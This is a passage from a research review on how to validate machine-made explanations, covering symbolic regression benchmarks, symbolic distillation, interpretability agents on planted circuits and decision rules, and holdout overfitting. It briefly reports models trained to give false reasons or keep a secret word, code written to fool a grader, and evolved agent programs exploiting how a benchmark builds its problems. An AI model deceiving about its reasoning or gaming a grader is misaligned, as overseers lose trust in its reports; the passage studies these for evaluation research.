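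Operon reached the same standard on 85% of the noiseless SRBench problems but recovered none of the formulas in ERBench. The difference between fitting and recovery explains only part of this gap, because the two benchmarks use different formulas and SRBench gives every program the operators its problems need.

*MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by scoring the same answers both ways. The paper's system uses a neural network to propose outlines of formulas, then repairs them by search. SBP-GP is a genetic programming system.

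| System | Problems | Near-perfect fit | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBP-GP | 30 easy Feynman equations | 87.3% | 8.0% |
| SBP-GP | The same, with irrelevant inputs added | 86.7% | 0% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 30 easy Feynman equations | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 50 hard Feynman equations | 53.2% | 34.8% |
| PySR | 12 short test formulas | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 12 short test formulas | 91.7% | 75.0% |

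PySR and MOSAIC-SR each fitted 11 of the 12 short formulas almost perfectly, but PySR recovered one and MOSAIC-SR recovered nine. Anyone who checked only the fit would have rated them equal. With irrelevant inputs added, SBP-GP fitted the data about as well as before but no longer recovered any formulas.

A program may also fit the data well but fail to recover the true formula because it lacks the necessary functions. Gao and colleagues' system can use a library of familiar functions to rewrite its long trained formulas. On separate artificial data, it recovered the true formula in 96 of 104 cases where the library contained the necessary functions. In 34 other cases, the true formula used two functions missing from the library. The system recovered none of these formulas, although its relative error was below one in a million.

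Some researchers object to exact recovery as a measure. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) calls it brittle because software cannot always tell that two formulas are equivalent, and many different formulas can fit the data equally well. It measures prediction error inside and outside the original range instead. The first problem seems small in practice, since Kahlmeyer and colleagues got the same results from an algebraic check as from evaluating both formulas at 1,000 random points. The second problem is a limit of the data, so changing the measure doesn't remove it. But testing outside the range can be used in real research, where exact recovery can't be measured because nobody knows the true formula.

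Gao and colleagues argue that a discovered formula need not be the true one, as long as it is accurate within the range of the data and consistent with established theory. Such a formula is enough for an engineer whose machine will stay within that range, but not for someone who wants to know what happens at temperatures or distances that nobody has measured.

### How researchers now compare programs

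Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, updated SRBench. They compared 25 methods on 24 datasets, with 30 runs per dataset, after tuning the settings of most methods. They plot how often each method reaches each level of R² instead of giving one overall ranking. No method was best on all the datasets. Their summary plot uses each method's highest test score in 30 runs. They describe this as optimistic, and it is biased upward, as the best of many scores always is.

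Half of the datasets come from physics and astronomy, mostly with an accepted law for comparison. For each one, Aldeia and colleagues list the formula that came closest to the accepted law in accuracy and size. Kepler's third law says that a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5. From data on six planets, the closest formula was

period = 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

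where a is the distance and both quantities are in rescaled units. Its R² was 1.00 to two decimal places. But tanh never exceeds 1, so this formula never gives a period above 2.76, however distant the planet. Only one method recovered any of the laws: the Leavitt law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period.

On noisy data, an unusually good fit can be a sign of overfitting. The accepted law for Hubble's measurements of galaxies doesn't have a perfect R², because the measurements contain errors. Aldeia and colleagues warn that a more complex formula with a higher R² than the law is often fitting the noise.

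### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Researchers can also run symbolic regression on a neural network, to find a formula for what one of its components computes. They call this symbolic distillation. Cranmer and colleagues used it in 2020 on networks trained to predict the motion of interacting particles. They recovered known force laws, and also found a new formula related to the density of dark matter. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, turned the method into general software, released in February 2026. It works as follows:

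1. Run the network on sample data and record the component's inputs and outputs.
2. Use PySR to fit a separate formula to each output.
3. Put the formulas in the component's place.
4. Measure how much worse the network performs. The rest of the network can also be trained further to compensate.

PySR finds the best formula of each size and then chooses the one with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added size. In one run, going from size 16 to 18 cut the error from 0.0260 to 0.0128, a fall of 0.35 per unit. Going from 18 to 20 cut it only to 0.0125, or 0.01 per unit, so PySR chose the formula of size 18. Apart from constants, it was

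m₂ × (Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³

where m₂ is the mass of the other particle, r is the distance to it, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical parts of that distance. Since Δx and Δy grow in proportion to r, this is an inverse-square force, which was the correct law for that system.

This run was one of many with networks that predict how particles accelerate. One component of each network takes the properties of two particles and outputs a "message", a list of numbers describing how one affects the other. A second component predicts a particle's acceleration from the sum of these messages. Tan and colleagues trained five versions of the network on each of four force laws and fitted formulas to two numbers in each message, which gave eight chances per version to find the right form.

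The standard version, whose messages had 100 numbers, did so four times. Two versions that ended up with only two numbers per message, matching the two dimensions of the simulated world, did so all eight times, though some of these formulas contained small extra constants or left out one direction. A network with 100 numbers per message can spread the force across many of them, so no single number has a simple formula. When a message has only two numbers, each has to be a linear combination of the force's horizontal and vertical parts.

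The networks' accuracy was a poor guide to which of them would yield the correct law. For electrically charged particles, the standard network had a slightly lower error than a version limited to two numbers from the start (18.2 against 19.1), but neither of the standard network's formulas was right. For particles joined by springs, another version had an error about 30 times that of the standard network, yet both of that version's formulas had the right form.

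Tan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on planetary motion. The transformers' predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten data points from each of three physical systems and penalised them for violating the equation that governs each system. For heat spreading along a rod, the fitted formula was sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t), while the true solution was sin(3.142x) × e^(−1.974t). The formula for a damped oscillator had the right general form but missed a small shift in timing. The method recovered the solutions impressively well, but the researchers had supplied the underlying laws.

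### Replacing parts of a language model

Language-model components are much harder to describe with formulas. Tan and colleagues studied the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers. Each block takes in 1,536 numbers per token and outputs another 1,536. Symbolic regression cannot handle so many variables, so they compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to eight, then fitted a formula for each output number.

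They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model scored 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced blocks with formulas, removed the blocks, or kept them but compressed their inputs and outputs.

| Blocks changed | Replaced with formulas | Removed | Compressed only |
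|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 10.06 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 58.73 |

Replacing one block with formulas raised perplexity by 0.44, and removing the block raised it by 0.57, so the formulas prevented only about a fifth of the damage. The small rise therefore doesn't show that the formulas captured most of what the block does. With ten blocks replaced, the formulas prevented about half of the damage, but the model was far worse than the original.

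Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the loss, since compression alone did about as much damage as the formulas, or more. In the second layer, however, compression raised perplexity by 4.8, while adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. The table omits this block because it covers only the ten blocks whose replacement raised perplexity least.

They also fitted formulas to the answers that another small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave to arithmetic questions. For multiplying two three-digit numbers, PySR chose

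x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)))

instead of x₀ × x₁, although the correct formula was among its candidates. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms in such formulas as systematic errors by the model. Here, however, the extra term barely affects most products and becomes enormous for a few values of x₀, such as 132, where the denominator is almost zero. It may therefore be fitting a few individual mistakes. Scoring both formulas on new multiplications would help to settle this.

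### What does a successful replacement show?

If a network works equally well when a formula replaces one of its components, the formula imitates that component closely enough for the task on the inputs tried. The component may behave differently on other inputs, which a researcher can check by running it on them. Tan and colleagues fitted and tested the Qwen formulas on text from Wikipedia, so their results are little evidence of how well the formulas work on computer code or arithmetic.

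Replacing a component with a formula can also improve a network even when the formula describes the component badly. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced its central component with formulas. The network predicted the original trajectory better than the formulas did, but the formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new trajectories. This makes them more useful for forecasting the system. However, they don't reproduce the network's mistakes, so they would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network behaves on new trajectories.

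Even a formula that matches a component on every possible input can leave open how the component computes its output. Gao and colleagues note that their networks can multiply two quantities without a multiplication unit, by using squares:

uv = ¼ × [(u + v)² − (u − v)²]

Suppose a network component computes uv as ((u + v)² − (u − v)²) / 4. For u = 3 and v = 2, this gives (25 − 1) / 4, or 6. Symbolic regression on the component's inputs and outputs could recover uv exactly, but it would not show that the component computes squares. If a researcher set the second square to 0 inside the network, the output would change to 6.25. The researcher could not have predicted this from the formula uv, because nothing in it corresponds to that square.

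## How do automated explanations fare when the answer is known or can be tested?

In symbolic regression benchmarks, researchers can check whether a method recovers the exact formula because they generated the data from it. Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a language model's features, so researchers often compare a new explanation with an older one written by another program. When the two disagree, either may be wrong.

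Researchers can check an automated explanation by comparing it with a mechanism they planted in the network, or by testing whether it predicts the result of a new experiment.

### Errors in the answer key

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how much harm poor reference labels can do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, given only each feature's direction in the activations. GPT-4.1-mini compared each description with the feature's label on Neuronpedia and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The average score on held-out features was 0.76. The researchers examined 100 of the descriptions that scored 0 to find the cause.

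| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
| The judge was mistaken | 11% |
| The feature was active too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| Other errors by the explainer | 27.7% |

In more than half of the cases, the error came from the reference label or the judge. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its reference label mentioned technical terms about computation, while the trained model correctly described phrases that express contrast. Li and colleagues attribute about 46% of the cases to the explainer, but this includes errors on rarely active features. Explainer errors on other features account for only 27.7% of the cases.

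The analysis covered only descriptions that had failed, so it missed any that got full marks by repeating a wrong reference label. Finding those would require a similar check of the high scores. The model's true average was therefore not necessarily higher than 0.76.

### Circuits with a known design

Planting a mechanism removes the first of these problems. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes the main earlier efforts. FIND (2023) tested whether programs could describe functions whose workings they could not see, though these functions were not circuits in a network. Tracr (2023) converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every component has a known purpose, but the weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench addressed this by training new transformers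 to use Tracr's circuits, with a penalty if any component outside the circuit affected the output.

Khan and colleagues described the role of each of the 163 components in 84 of the InterpBench networks. In one network, the input "c, x, a" gives the output 0, 1/2, 1/3, which is the share of tokens so far that are "x". One component detects each "x", and an attention head computes the running share. They left out two networks for the gift task because Haklay and colleagues had shown that a language model may recite the circuit for that task from memory.

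The HyVE agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal with an intervention such as activation patching. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then picks one of five role tags, writes a description, and identifies the task the whole circuit performs. Two language models judged the descriptions and the identified task, and the lower of their two scores counted.

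| Model running the agent | Right role tag | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

A simple rule might predict the role tags almost as well as Qwen does. The circuits contain 43 attention heads and 120 other components, and the tags "aggregator" and "router" together also occur exactly 43 times, which suggests that they all belong to attention heads. If so, a rule that calls every attention head an aggregator and everything else a mapper would get 64% right without running the network, compared with Qwen's 67%. The description scores are harder to match with such a rule, but the best of them is only 0.59.

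The stronger models usually proposed component roles that fitted their observations, but they often tested those proposals badly. For example, in a network that detects spam keywords, an agent proposed that one component combined information from earlier tokens, but its planned experiment didn't check whether earlier tokens mattered. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run.

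When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, the share of tasks identified fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, ten with Claude, three with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen. But an agent can also identify the task without testing. On 31 of the networks, they compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent that was free to choose its own method. Both identified about 77% of the tasks. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

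### Planted decision rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed their benchmark around this last problem. If an agent can work out the answer from a model's ordinary outputs, its success doesn't show whether its interpretability tool helped. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car, of which one to four matter, and decide whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree, which tests one fact after another.

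A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and the rest gave no reason. An agent sees a model's decisions on ten cases, sometimes with one tool's output for those cases. It then writes down a rule and uses it to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

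| What the agent receives besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

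Only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. Gradients measure how much a small change in each fact would shift the model between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Sparse autoencoder features and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, made little difference. Circuit tracing lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points. When the model gave true reasons, reading them worked better than any tool.

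A program without a language model did nearly as well as relevance patching. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes, which gave 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. It had no access to the network's activations, but its designers had built in the fact that the rule was a decision tree. Knowing the form of the answer helped about as much as the gradients did, much as having the right operators helps a symbolic regression program.

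Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's decision beyond what the agent already has. If the output only repeats what is in the transcript, I is 0 and the best possible accuracy cannot rise. If I is 0.005, that accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. The limit applies to an ideal predictor, so a real agent may still benefit from a tool that points out something it had overlooked.

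The researchers then checked what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens therefore showed that the model was processing a fact such as a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

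Prediction accuracy also understated the benefit of relevance patching. A rule that depends on four facts has 15 branching points, too many for ten examples to determine. Every agent got between 57% and 61% of these cases right, while always giving the more common answer would get 50% to 60%. But relevance patching still helped agents name the right facts on these rules, raising the F1 score for the facts named from 34% to 57%.

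### How much do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

The InterpBench circuits average about two components, and training discouraged the rest of the network from contributing. Natural circuits can include backups and components that only appear important. Khan and colleagues therefore also ran their agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and compared its descriptions with roles they had established by intervention. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong, because it often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause. This is a single circuit, but it shows that a ranking on planted circuits may not hold elsewhere.

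In fine-tuned models, the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied greatly with the training method. The habits were often hardest to detect when they had been mixed into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire them.

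Zhong and colleagues argue that their planted rules are an easy case, so tools that fail on them are unlikely to succeed on real models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *How to train your model organism*. They examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged them. The models' conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Part of its failure in Pando may therefore be due to the damage, although this is a correlation.

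Planting a behaviour can therefore bias a test in either direction. Narrow training may leave an obvious trace that makes the behaviour too easy to find, or it may harm the model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that no one had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to prompts that mostly come from real users, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When an agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the names had caused the error.

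The researchers based their claims only on the measured effects of the edits, without assuming that CHIVE's written explanations were correct. Each claim was that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. After filtering out vague, unrepeatable or confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The filtering did not affect the main result.

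A predictor agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features with their automatic labels.

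The table gives the results for Gemma. The score is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
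| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. None of the settings gave a gain, even though picking the best of many should favour the tools.

The tools' outputs did change the predictors' answers. In one conversation, Gemma had to call a tool for a streaming website and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name and that changing the default would make no difference.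 Changing it eliminated the behaviour. The predictor's explanation was a reasonable reading of the descriptions, and only the experiment showed that it was false.

Such outputs usually describe both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connect them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. The tool made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

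Even if these tools are meant only to suggest explanations, not to choose between them, a language model may be able to suggest the same explanations from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

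The test let predictors only read activations, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, so the tools may have had little room to help. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) add that most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas Anthropic uses these tools in its safety reports to study more complex conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader. Such conduct may leave clearer traces in the activations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. Barez and colleagues call making such tools useful to interpretability agents an open challenge.

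### Testing a feature label with new prompts

For a single feature, experiments are simpler, because a researcher can write new text and see whether the feature is active. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built their agent to do this. For each competing explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs the model on them. It then ranks the explanations by their average position on seven measures:

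- detection and fuzzing, both scored by a language model;
- a language model's ratings of how well active and inactive examples fit the explanation;
- the similarity between the explanation's wording and the examples, according to an embedding model;
- a language model's overall rating of the explanation;
- the statistical significance of the difference in activation between the two groups of prompts;
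- the size of that difference, divided by the typical spread within a group.

Since chance could account for most of the revised explanations' wins, the individual cases are more informative. For the feature active on informal French, the best revision improved the label's average rank from 4.07 out of five to 1.92. For another feature, revision made the label worse. The original label, about medical research, ranked second. The revisions changed it to "pharmacology and geometry terms" and then added Spanish word forms, and all the listed revisions ranked below the original. The agent concluded that the feature had several meanings.

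Only the last two measures are calculated directly from the feature's activations, without another model judging the examples. They are nearly the same measure, because with 12 prompts in each group, the significance test's statistic is the standardised difference multiplied by √6. The two will therefore rank explanations in almost the same order. The paper's appendix defines the groups by whether the feature was active. Taken literally, this would make the difference large for any explanation, because the prompts would be grouped by the same activations that are then compared. The main text describes a sounder method, in which the explanation determines the groups.

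The agent also uses the same seven measures to guide its revisions and to choose the winner, so none of them is a held-out test.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Pando and CHIVE both found that the labelled features of sparse autoencoders did not help agents predict a model's behaviour, whether the model was a small one with an artificial rule or a much larger one with naturally acquired habits. In both studies, tools that read activations mostly revealed what the model was processing, which the agent could already see in the prompt, rather than which part of the prompt determined the answer.

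Other tests with planted behaviours found that the same kinds of tools helped a lot. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools succeeded there because narrow training leaves obvious traces. For example, some researchers have trained models to keep a word secret. An agent can find the word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. This doesn't work in CHIVE, where the cause is in the prompt among many other things, or in Pando, where all ten facts are visible. That may be why Pando's results resemble CHIVE's more than they resemble those of other tests with planted behaviours.

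Gradients are harder to compare because they helped in Pando but were not among the tools in CHIVE. They estimate the effect of changing an input, which is close to what the CHIVE predictors had to guess, so they are an obvious tool to test next.

An explanation can also do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. In Pando, an agent could name most of the right facts and still predict little better than chance because it had the wrong thresholds. Only comparison with the planted rule showed that its explanation was partly right. In CHIVE, Claude scored 0.814 by reading the conversation, without any information about the network's activations. Predicting a model's behavior well is therefore weak evidence of having explained how its components produce it.

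## How should a machine-made explanation be validated?

A false explanation can pass almost any single test. For example, scoring a label on new text exposes a lucky guess, but not a label that relies on a spurious cue present in both the old and new text. Validation therefore needs several checks, each aimed at a different error. The protocol below combines checks from symbolic regression and interpretability in an order that suits feature labels, though most of the checks also work for formulas and circuits. Evidence supports each step individually, but the full sequence is untested.

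| Step | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use separate data to propose, select and confirm | A label that fits accidents of the examples used in the search | A flaw that all the data share |
| 2. Log every candidate tried | A lucky winner from a search that nobody reported | Labels that a model considered but never wrote down |
| 3. Score rules that ignore the explanation | Test items that give away the answer | Giveaways that nobody thought to look for |
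| 4. Score a shuffled explanation | A score that doesn't depend on the explanation | A label that is too broad or incomplete |
| 5. Repeat the analysis on a random-weight network | Structure wrongly credited to training | A wrong label for something the network did learn |
| 6. Run the whole pipeline several times | A label that depends on the random seed or the sample | A mistake that every run makes |
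| 7. Test inputs from outside the original range | A label that holds only for one kind of text | Failures on kinds of text still untried |
| 8. Predict the result of an intervention, then run it | A label that matches when the feature is active but not what it does | A rival explanation that predicts the same result |

In step 1, the researcher should divide the text by document. Two passages from the same contract share a topic and wording, so putting one in the search and the other in the final test would make the test too easy.

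The log in step 2 matters because a reader who receives only the final analysis can't tell how many others were possible. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, using defensible choices about whom to include and which other factors to adjust for. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported 0.855. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the first agent's estimate, a fall of 0.045 points in symptoms for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, lies within the second agent's confidence interval of −0.05 to +0.06. A reader with a log of both analyses could have inferred a small effect that depends on how the data are analysed.

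Steps 3 and 4 set the baseline for the score. For example, a score of 0.9 is no evidence for a label on the fuzzing items where Chen got 0.97 by counting marks.

For step 5, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that take less compute than randomising a whole network, such as redrawing the weights of one block, rotating one layer's activations at random, or using a partly trained copy. Several need at most one run of the network. These alternatives also test narrower claims. Redrawing one block, for instance, shows whether the result depends on what that block learned.

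In step 8, the researcher has to write the prediction down before seeing the result, because almost any change to a network alters its output a little, and a plausible story is easy to find afterwards. For example, if the correct label for a feature is "stop" after "don't" or "won't", changing "don't stop" to "please stop" should switch the feature off. If the broader label "the word stop" were correct, the change should have no effect. A researcher might also predict that forcing the feature on after "bus stop" will make "until" a more likely next word. If a guess is right half the time, five guesses in a row will all be right once in 32 attempts on average.

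### Why a holdout wears out

Held-out data protect against overfitting only while they have little influence on the search for an explanation. Each score used to guide the search depends partly on chance features of the held-out examples, so a long search can end up fitting those features.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a holdout can make a useless rule look accurate. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and split them evenly between a training set and a holdout. An analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a simple vote. The vote was over 63% accurate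 on the holdout, although no rule could average better than 50% on new data.

The 63% comes from how the analyst chose the attributes. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. Their correlations with the label average about 0.015 in the holdout, because the analyst rejected all the smaller ones. Adding up 500 such attributes gives a signal of about 7.6, against noise of √500, or about 22.4. A signal a third as large as the noise gives the right answer 63% of the time. The analyst never trained on the holdout, but checking each attribute against it still inflated the accuracy measured there.

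Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the holdout. Whenever the analyst asks how well something scores, the program does the following:

1. It computes the score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
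4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst could have computed the training score without help, so an answer in step 2 reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. An analyst whose search seldom overfits can therefore ask a great many questions. In the experiment, the program prevented the false result with a threshold of 0.04. The analyst still found a good classifier when the researchers made 20 of the attributes truly informative.

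The formal guarantee requires much more data. For a budget of one, the theorem's formula gives about 1.7 million holdout examples to keep 1,000 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000, and they note that their settings were looser than the proof requires.

### Does this happen in practice?

Recent experiments with AI agents gave conflicting results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation set. The models did about as well on a separate set that the agents never used. In another version, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far, and they did at least as well as with full scores.

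One-bit feedback also makes it simple to guarantee a limit on the error. If a search makes 50 attempts and seven of them set a new record, including the first, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. The search can therefore end in at most that many ways, and correcting for that many comparisons limits the error to 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unused data. The researchers then asked a fresh agent, without access to the validation set, to reproduce each model from a description of at most 128 tokens. It failed on all 38 and on only six of the other 64. This suggests a further test for a pipeline with a suspiciously good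 score, which is to check whether a fresh agent can reproduce its advantage from a short written description.

A search in *cua-speedrun* (2026) overfitted without any such instruction. A coding agent looked for ways to estimate an AI model's average score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and the only feedback it received was the average error when each model in turn was left out. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent had no data on, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

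The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, while the other search had only six models. Interpretability pipelines often test a label on about 50 passages, which is closer to six than to 5,000. With 50 examples, the 4.7-point guarantee widens to 47 points, which is useless.

For most features, the simplest solution is to collect new text whenever the old holdout has influenced the search. This doesn't work for very rare features. Thresholdout doesn't work for them either, because chance differences between small samples would far exceed its threshold.

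Even an unused holdout can share a flaw with the search data. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined programs that a search had evolved to control a language-model agent. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, it attributes an average of 89% of the improvement to overfitting. Some programs contained fixed solutions, or recipes that exploited how the benchmark constructs its problems. They still did almost perfectly on the test set because its problems are constructed the same way. Steps 3 and 7 of the protocol are more likely to expose such a flaw than more data of the same kind.

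### How ERBench protects its hidden formulas

A public benchmark loses reliability faster than a private holdout because many groups test against it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues designed ERBench's procedure to slow this down. Users run their own programs on data from the benchmark's 1,000 secret formulas.

For each request, the website generates new data and shuffles the problems, the data points within each problem, and the variables. A problem with the formula x₂ − x₁ might be second in one request and first in the next, with its formula changed to x₁ − x₂. The website also issues an ID number that determines the shuffling. The user submits formulas with that number, and the website uses it to recreate the shuffled answers and score the formulas. It returns only scores for the whole set, and the number then expires.

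Each safeguard helps prevent something the others allow. If a user submitted one serious answer and 999 blanks, a recovery rate of 0.1% would show that the answer was right, even though the website gave only a total. Shuffling makes it harder to find the same problem in the next request, and because each number works only once, the user can't try a second answer on the same data.

The procedure doesn't stop people from testing many systems and publishing the best. If 20 systems each had a 29% chance of recovering each formula, independently, the best would appear to recover about 32%. Real systems tend to succeed on the same formulas, so the bias would usually be smaller. A similar website for interpretability could keep passages and activations secret, accept labels for a set of features, and return only their average score.

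### How many fresh examples does confirmation take?

Suppose a search has produced many candidate labels, and a researcher wants to know which of them have a balanced accuracy above 0.5, the level of guessing. The researcher wants a 90% chance of detecting a label whose true value is 0.6, and at most a 5% chance of accepting any worthless label. The 5% covers all the tests together, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, so the researcher uses a Bonferroni correction and divides it among the candidates. The number of examples per candidate is approximately

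n = [(z₁ × √(0.5 × 0.5) + z₂ × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

Here z₁ is the number of standard deviations that a worthless label exceeds with the permitted probability, and z₂ is 1.28, for a 90% chance of detection. The test is one-sided because it only needs to show whether a label is better than guessing.

| Candidates tested | Permitted error for each | z₁ | Examples for each | Scorings in total |
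|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 210 | 210 |
| 5 | 1% | 2.33 | 321 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 662 | 662,000 |

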